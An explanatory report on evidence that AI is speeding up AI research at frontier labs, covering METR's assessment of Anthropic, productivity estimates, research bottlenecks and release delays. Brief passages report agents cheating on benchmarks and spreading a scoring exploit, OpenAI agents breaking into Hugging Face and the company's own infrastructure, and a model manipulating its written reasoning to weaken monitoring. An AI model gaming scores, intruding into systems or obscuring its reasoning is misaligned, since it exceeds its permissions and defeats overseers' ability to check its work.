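Anthropic tested smaller decisions in a study of 129 real research sessions from early 2026. In each, a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (November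 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

This was a generous test, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A rough calculation combines the two results. If a fraction *q* of a researcher's choices are bad ones, the model should win about

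0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if *q* is above about 68%. Few researchers are likely to choose badly that often, so letting the model make every decision would probably make research worse. But the model could still be useful for a second opinion when a researcher seems to be stuck.

The judge might also favour suggestions from models like itself. The low win rate in the second set suggests this bias isn't overwhelming but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either figure alone, provided the judge treated both models alike.

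### Faster research or a sudden breakthrough

A lab can benefit from an agent that carries out research well but chooses research directions badly, because people can choose the directions. Anthropic argues that such an agent would be enough for a compounding acceleration, even if Claude never develops good research taste. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The 20 small improvements to nanochat fit this description. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much frontier research consists of improving a known score and how much depends on open-ended questions. The larger the open-ended share, the more human judgement will limit the pace of research.

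A breakthrough requires someone to recognise an unusually good idea and persist with it. In the shadow evaluations, the agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis and dropped it after small, weak tests. Ideas like the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule show little of their value in small tests, so agents with this habit would tend to drop the ideas most likely to produce a jump in capability.

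Better models may lose the habit, but the evidence for improving judgement is mixed. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.5 on the research detours, but Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method that works, after several bad results. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

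Faster execution could make breakthroughs more frequent even if people still have to choose the direction. About three large algorithmic advances have changed the leading models in the past decade. If agents let people test three times as many ideas, and the lab has enough chips for the larger tests, there might be up to nine in the next decade. That would greatly speed up progress, but these experiments give no reason to expect any single advance to be larger than past ones.

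## What company records and outside assessors show about research speed

If agents let researchers test more ideas, the effect should appear first in the labs that use them most. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their staff work with agents, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. The companies mostly count hours, lines of code and opinions, which are easier to measure than progress. Much of the disagreement is about how to estimate the rate of progress from those counts.

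### What the companies count

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, often using several agents at once. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

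The most widely quoted figure is that in mid-August research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.14 is about 25 hours. One agent running day and night, or three running during office hours, would almost reach that figure. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) suggests that the gain may come from the longer shift rather than from cleverer work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that running time is not a count of discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends all night on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in the same time.

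OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some idea of where they are, using figures from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

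Anthropic's figures are mostly about code. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

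In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried to work out how large an overstatement it is. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. In the simplest version of the model,

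research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. AI would then be as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything.

This version assumes a moderate degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa also varied that assumption, using the same σ that economists use for chips and researchers. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies in each case, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

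| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent on code | Overall speed-up of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use without other work, people will write eight times as much only when coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for the rest of the job. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the same eightfold increase.

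Lines of code are a poor measure, however, because AI systems tend to write more of them for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the researcher's overall speed-up to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks the real increase in useful code could be nearer 2.5-fold, because much of the new code may have very little value. That would reduce the overall speed-up to about 1.6. Kwa still favours an overall speed-up of around 2.5 but says that others at METR disagree.

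The value of the extra work is hard to judge, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI. If the company would not have paid an engineer to spend four years on the fixes, they were presumably worth less than that much of an engineer's time, and an estimate that credits AI with all four years is too high.

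### What people think AI does for them

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

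METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. In May 2026 METR (2026) turned to a survey as a cheap complement to such trials, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

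Estimates of the speedup also depend on what is being measured. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things that a fourfold gain could mean. One measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to be high because last week's work included tasks people took on only because AI made them easy. Another is how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI altogether. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration" and considers it the more useful measure. A third is how many extra staff would provide the same benefit as AI, but hiring four times as many people helps much less than making the existing ones four times as fast.

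When Anthropic first published the fourfold estimate, it did not make clear which of these it meant. Redwood Research's best guess for the speed-up of all work was only 1.55, with low confidence. It also proposed a rough way to convert such a number into a rate of progress:

speed-up of algorithmic progress = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

speed-up of all AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of algorithmic progress) + ⅓

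The second line reflects a guess that a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. With experiment compute held at its usual level, the estimates for Anthropic convert as follows:

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate, from code | 2.5 | 1.4 |
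| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |

By this formula, doubling the rate of AI progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3. The result depends heavily on the exponent, for which Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a true fourfold speed-up of labour would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. In April, Anthropic was far more conservative, estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that figure and noted that Anthropic had not published the model behind it.

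### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead estimated how fast Anthropic's models themselves were improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

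METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place released and unreleased models on one timeline, which outsiders with only launch dates cannot do.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

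That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter more. METR had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the index's tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that suddenly passes many of them has improved less than its score suggests. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

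The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the later rise just corrects that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them hides some of its real gains. Choosing between these explanations would require tests that no company could have trained for.

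Part of the rise may also come from Anthropic catching up with Google, which led Anthropic by four points on Epoch AI's public index in November 2025. The AECI uses a different scale, but if the gap on it was similar, closing that gap would account for about a seventh of the year's rise. Excluding that share would lower the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times its old level.

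The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much to credit AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and both could be right about their own teams.

In informal Slack polls, staff said that in October the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Redwood Research's formula, a true twelvefold speed-up of labour would make AI progress about 2.9 times as fast, close to the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimated, as the developers in the earlier trial did, or a shortage of experiments slows research more than the formula allows.

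Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, takes the polls more seriously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's doubling and works backwards:

1. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, to between two and three times its old rate.
2. Researchers need chips as well as time to test ideas. If the two matter equally, the speed-up of labour must be the square of the speed-up of algorithmic progress, or between 4 and 9.
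3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

Cotra notes that this fits the twelvefold figure surprisingly well. But the calculation assumes the doubling and so cannot confirm it. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, Redwood Research's formula would give a labour speed-up of about 2.3 times, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code.

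METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though employees described early signs of such work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's warning that the whole effect might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Agents have also done far better on such tasks in controlled tests.

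### The evidence readers cannot see

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

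The redactions leave the index results and many of their weaknesses public, so a sceptic can dispute the figure of 1.9. But they hide most of METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and most of its analysis of bottlenecks. Those findings matter most for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even with full access, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

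Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic had some reason to want a lower estimate of the speedup, since a doubling of research speed would cross one of its own safety thresholds, so its agreement with METR is some evidence for METR's conclusions.

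### Whether progress had doubled by the summer

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses the threshold when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research.

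Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report drew heavily on evidence the public could not see.

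Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public position was that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

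The private report also gave figures for several leading indicators, and METR calculated that one of them put progress at 1.97 times its earlier pace. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

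Anthropic's public wording was literally accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But no available method can measure the rate of progress to within 0.03 when reasonable analyses of the same index range from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic disclosed in the private version that the threshold was within the margin of error, but left that out of the public version. METR's criticism therefore seems fair, even if the true figure in July was well below 2.

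In April Anthropic described the acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a doubling. In early November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. This holds only if the estimate of about 2 is right and most of the increase comes from AI, which METR considers both likely but not certain.

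### A jump or a faster trend

These records are much better evidence about acceleration than about jumps. Agent-hours and lines of code build up gradually, and an average over a year would hide a sudden gain in any one month. The AECI scores could reveal a jump, and they already contain one candidate in Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The public models alone could be consistent with that explanation. After a one-off jump, the fitted rate of progress should drift back towards its old value as later models arrive. Instead, the estimate rose from about 1.7, in the report accompanying a recent Haiku model, to 1.9 once METR included the newer internal models.

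A jump and an acceleration could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The new trend is about 29 points a year, against about 15 before. Over the year from October 2025, the competing accounts then predict roughly these gains:

| Account | Gain over the year |
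|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 15 points |
| Jump at Mythos Preview in April, then the old rate | 21 points |
| Jump in April, then 1.63 times the old rate | 26 points |
| Steady progress at 1.9 times the old rate | 29 points |

The last two differ by only three points, about the size of the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index. If the acceleration continues, they will become easier to tell apart, because a past jump adds a fixed 5.8 points while the effect of a faster rate keeps growing. For now, METR's data make a pure jump unlikely but cannot show whether a smaller one contributed.

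The unreleased models are also a direct check on whether Anthropic was hiding a large leap. The August report described one, "Model 2", which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, the best released model, which is less than three weeks of progress at the new rate. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

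Model 2's lead was larger in research, the work that matters most here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. One test is weak evidence, and the fact that Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor suggests that the results are noisy. But a lab could build a model mainly for its own research, and a general index would then understate the model's lead in that work.

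## Conditions inside a lab that would make a jump more likely

A model that is very good at research can speed up a lab only as far as the slower parts of the work allow. Take an invented research cycle of ten working days. A researcher writes code for four days, waits four days for experiments to finish, and spends two days deciding what the results mean and what to try next. If AI makes coding *c* times as fast, experiments *e* times as fast and decisions *d* times as fast, then

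speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / (0.4/*c* + 0.4/*e* + 0.2/*d*)

| Stages that become ten times as fast | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 1 |
| Coding | 6.4 days | 1.6 |
| Coding and decisions | 4.6 days | 2.2 |
| Coding, decisions and experiments | 1 day | 10 |

Faster coding and faster experiments each save 3.6 days. But faster coding cuts the total from ten days to 6.4, while faster experiments cut it from 4.6 days to one, which is a much larger proportional gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In this example, whichever stage is sped up last brings the largest gain. A lab could therefore get modest benefits from AI for years and then a very large one when it removes its last bottleneck.

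The last bottleneck may still disappear gradually. If experiments first become twice as fast, the whole cycle runs at 3.8 times its original speed, and if they become four times as fast, it runs at 6.3 times. Staff would see a steep acceleration in several stages. Even a sudden tenfold speed-up would at first raise only the rate of progress, so outsiders would see a jump only if a long training run combined many improvements in one model.

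The calculation assumes that each stage must wait for the one before it and that every cycle is equally productive. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and hurried decisions may be worse. If the lab needed twice as many cycles for each improvement, the tenfold speed-up would be only fivefold.

Researchers also rarely sit idle while an experiment runs. If they work on several projects at once, each cycle takes only six days of their own time. Making coding ten times as fast cuts that to 2.4 days, so they can complete 2.5 times as many cycles. Making decisions ten times as fast as well cuts it to 0.6 days, which allows ten times as many cycles even though each experiment takes as long as before. But the lab then needs enough chips to run ten times as many experiments. If its chips are already fully used, faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

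Parallel work doesn't speed up a line of research in which each experiment depends on the last, so the cycle for that research still takes 4.6 days. Cotra likewise compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, rather than to having a team of ten.

OpenAI's records suggest that AI has sped up coding much more than decisions. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026 most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The amount of text is an imperfect guide, because an important decision may take only one sentence.

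### Platforms that agents can operate

An agent that can write an experiment but can't start it has to wait for a person. Labs avoid this delay by keeping their code in one place and letting agents submit jobs to the cluster, read the error messages and change the settings. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster, and Claude traced the fault that was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs.

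OpenAI's staff say that coding agents are excellent at fixing faults in research infrastructure, and the company has published some evidence of how much difference this makes. Researchers now post fewer new requests per day in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that has taken over those requests. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

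The fall in requests is better evidence than a poll about productivity, because people ask for help when they are stuck, which doesn't require them to estimate anything. But it doesn't show how many faults occurred or how long each one took to fix. Some researchers may now spend just as long working through a problem with an agent. The channel also covers only faults that people would once have reported, so it doesn't show how often agents cause new ones.

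Small faults matter more as the rest of the cycle gets faster. Suppose one experiment in five fails because of an infrastructure fault that takes two days to fix. That adds an average of 0.4 days to each cycle, or 4% of the ten days in the example. If the rest of the cycle became ten times as fast and the faults still took two days to fix, they would take up 29% of the time, and the whole cycle would be only 7.4 times as fast.

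Agents that fix faults one at a time make progress faster but also smoother. Shared platforms can make progress more abrupt, because every project can benefit on the same day when a lab connects a better model to tools that everyone uses. These platforms also spread failures just as widely, as happened with the crashed jobs at Anthropic.

### Scores and small experiments

Agents can try thousands of ideas only if a program can check which ones worked. The program also has to be very accurate, because most ideas fail. Suppose agents test 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and the program passes every good one. If it also wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, 595 ideas pass and only 17% of them are good. People then have to sort through those 595, so checking becomes the bottleneck. If the program wrongly passes only 0.1% of the bad ideas, about 110 pass and 91% of them are good.

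Agents also look for ways to cheat on the test. Besides the agents that trained on test questions in PostTrainBench, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes others that downloaded saved models instead of doing the training. Such cheating can look exactly like a breakthrough, because the score jumps even though the underlying method hasn't changed.

Flaws in scoring can spread quickly when agents share their results. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others adopted the trick. Some agents objected, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints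 only afterwards. In a real lab, similar communication could spread a useful discovery just as fast.

Reliable automatic scoring makes a real jump more likely, because a lab that suddenly has more agents can get results from them without hiring more people to check their work. This applies mainly to tasks with a clear right answer.

Small experiments that reliably predict the results of large training runs also relieve a bottleneck, but they tend to make progress smoother. With the computation needed for one full run, a lab can test 1,000 ideas if each useful test takes 0.1% of that computation, but only ten if each takes 10%. Researchers can also use good small tests to estimate roughly how much a new method will help before they use it in a large model, so the gain is less likely to surprise them.

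When small tests are poor predictors of how large training runs will turn out, progress is slower and less even. The lab may overlook an idea like the Chinchilla rule, then gain a great deal at once from a large run. A lab is more likely to be surprised by its own results in this situation. Better tests would let it combine many known gains in a single model.

Outsiders know little about how well labs do this. Arize, a software company, says the leading developers regularly published their methods until around the time of GPT-4, then began to treat them as trade secrets. In 2026 Microsoft broke with this practice by publishing a 109-page technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, described an October report on the race to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at the companies' work.

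Secrecy about methods makes a large lead more likely because it gives one company more time to build on a discovery alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed more about their use of AI than about their methods. OpenAI has published figures on agents' running time and success rates, and on how it moves computing power between models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Such figures help outsiders judge research speed, but rivals can't use them to copy an improvement.

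### Moving chips between projects

A lab can test and use a promising idea much sooner if it can move chips to the project within days. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a natural test of how easily the company can do this. In July, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service used for training (a container is a sealed-off workspace for running software). The service came back with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

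On 7 August OpenAI limited researchers' use of one class of models, Astra, to higher-security environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

For a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with almost three times as many chips as Astra. Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI studied, and the total fell by only about 2%.

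So OpenAI had a surplus of ideas and experiments ready to run, rather than a surplus of chips. This fits the example in which faster coding produces more experiments than the chips can run. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for computing power that they could not use as planned under the new rules.

The case doesn't show that the replacement work was equally valuable. OpenAI had given the chips to Astra before the restrictions, presumably because it considered that work more important. The figures count chips, so they would be the same if researchers had replaced an excellent experiment with a mediocre one. Astra's allocation was also unusual before 7 August, since most of its reinforcement learning in the previous two and a half weeks was for testing the new safety and security measures.

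The July shutdown affected a service that many projects shared, so researchers had to adapt their work to the new environment before they could move chips. Under the August restrictions, they could move chips away from one model without that step. A lab can therefore reassign chips quickly only if the software its projects depend on keeps working.

OpenAI could presumably move chips in the other direction too. If it had moved all the chips in those workloads to Astra, Astra's allocation would have almost quadrupled. Fast reassignment makes a jump more likely because a lab can concentrate its resources on a discovery before rivals learn of it.

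Flexible computing power also lets a lab benefit more from faster researchers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Redwood Research's formula for how labour and research compute affect software progress. Under this formula, if AI speeds up labour fourfold, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same research compute and four times as fast if the lab also quadruples research compute.

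Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in this way. If it did, AI would explain less than half of the company's acceleration, rather than the 80% METR estimated. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in the formula, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain when both inputs grow by the same factor, and 55% of 80% is 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute is a separate budget. Tadepalli's argument depends on what a sensible company would have done, so records of how Anthropic allocated its research compute over the year would be a much better test.

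### More agents, training environments and newer models

Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more hesitantly.

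The use of agents could rise suddenly because the median researcher uses them much less than someone in the top tenth does. If better tools closed this gap, the median researcher's use would rise more than elevenfold. Some of the gap may reflect different jobs, and a researcher who spends more on agents doesn't necessarily discover more.

The number of agents a person can supervise depends on how often they need help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, one person can supervise six, but a better model that needs only one minute would raise that to sixty. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore greatly increase the number of agents at work, provided the lab had enough chips to run them and could coordinate their work.

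Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI leads. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in September. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude if the model can complete most of a task from a high-level request, under human supervision. AI-driven research used a smaller share of the company's research compute, about 12% in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

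If the two figures cover similar kinds of work, people still direct most of the expensive experiments, and Anthropic could speed up further by letting agents run more of them. But the figures come from different months and may rest on different definitions, so the gap between them may not mean much.

Agents can also build the environments that train their successors. New environments let a model practise more kinds of work, and agents can build many of them in parallel. Most will add a narrow skill, so progress will be broader and fairly smooth. A large batch could still cause a jump in one field if labs previously had no good way to train models for it.

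The quality of training environments is a more serious limit than their quantity. If 2% of a thousand environments have scoring errors, those 20 may teach the model to cheat. The models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, and they may have similar trouble designing training environments, because both need a sensible task and a reliable score.

A lab gains most from a new model by using it for research immediately. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build itself. Google DeepMind had earlier said that one of its models made its own training more efficient. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview before outsiders had access. It found that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these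 sessions, and changes in the tasks staff gave it could also have affected the rate.

Using each new model for research as soon as it is ready speeds up the feedback loop but makes each gain smaller. A lab that replaces its research model every month gets a series of small gains rather than the single larger gain it would get by waiting a year. Outsiders will still see large steps if the lab releases only one of its monthly models a year.

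### Human review and security

People can delay a lab's work even after agents have learned to do nearly all of it. If agents propose 800 code changes a day and reviewers can check only 100, the lab can use only 100. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Automated reviewers could relieve that bottleneck, and Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws.

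Anthropic tested this reviewer on bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs before they caused trouble. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that Claude adds something to human review. It doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because the test left out bugs that people had caught and Claude might have missed.

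Review differs from most other bottlenecks because a company can remove it by changing its rules. Better scoring and infrastructure take months of engineering, but managers could decide in an afternoon to let agents merge code or start large experiments without approval. If approval was the last slow stage, research would immediately become much faster without any new invention. Some of that gain would disappear if errors then spoiled long training runs.

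The July restrictions show how much OpenAI's security controls can slow research. Such controls probably also make progress more uneven, because researchers can keep developing ideas during a pause and then test them together when it ends. A two-week pause holds back little progress at the usual pace, but if agents had made research ten times as fast, it would hold back what would usually take about 20 weeks.

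Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. Labs currently monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning and newer models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. If a lab responds by adding more human checks, its research will slow. If it later finds a monitoring method it trusts, it could lift those checks on many projects at once.

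## Unreleased models, warning time and proposed safeguards

If a lab lifted its checks and research suddenly went much faster, nobody outside would see the difference until the lab released a better model or published its figures. Companies often start using their own models, which is called internal deployment, months before release.

A change in release delay can make steady progress look sudden, but a constant delay does not. If capability inside a lab rises by one point a month and every model comes out six months late, the public score rises just as steadily but stays six points lower. If the lab then releases its newest model immediately, the public score rises by six extra points, or half a year of progress, although nothing unusual has happened inside the lab.

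A growing delay before release can also hide an acceleration. Suppose progress inside the lab doubles from one point a month to two, while the delay starts at zero and grows by one month every two months. After a year the delay is six months, so the public has the model from month six. That model is 12 points better than the one at the start, the same gain the old rate would have produced in a year, but the lab's newest model is 24 points better. When the lab releases that one, the public gets a year of progress at the old rate in a single day. A lab can also cause such a jump by saving up several advances for one launch.

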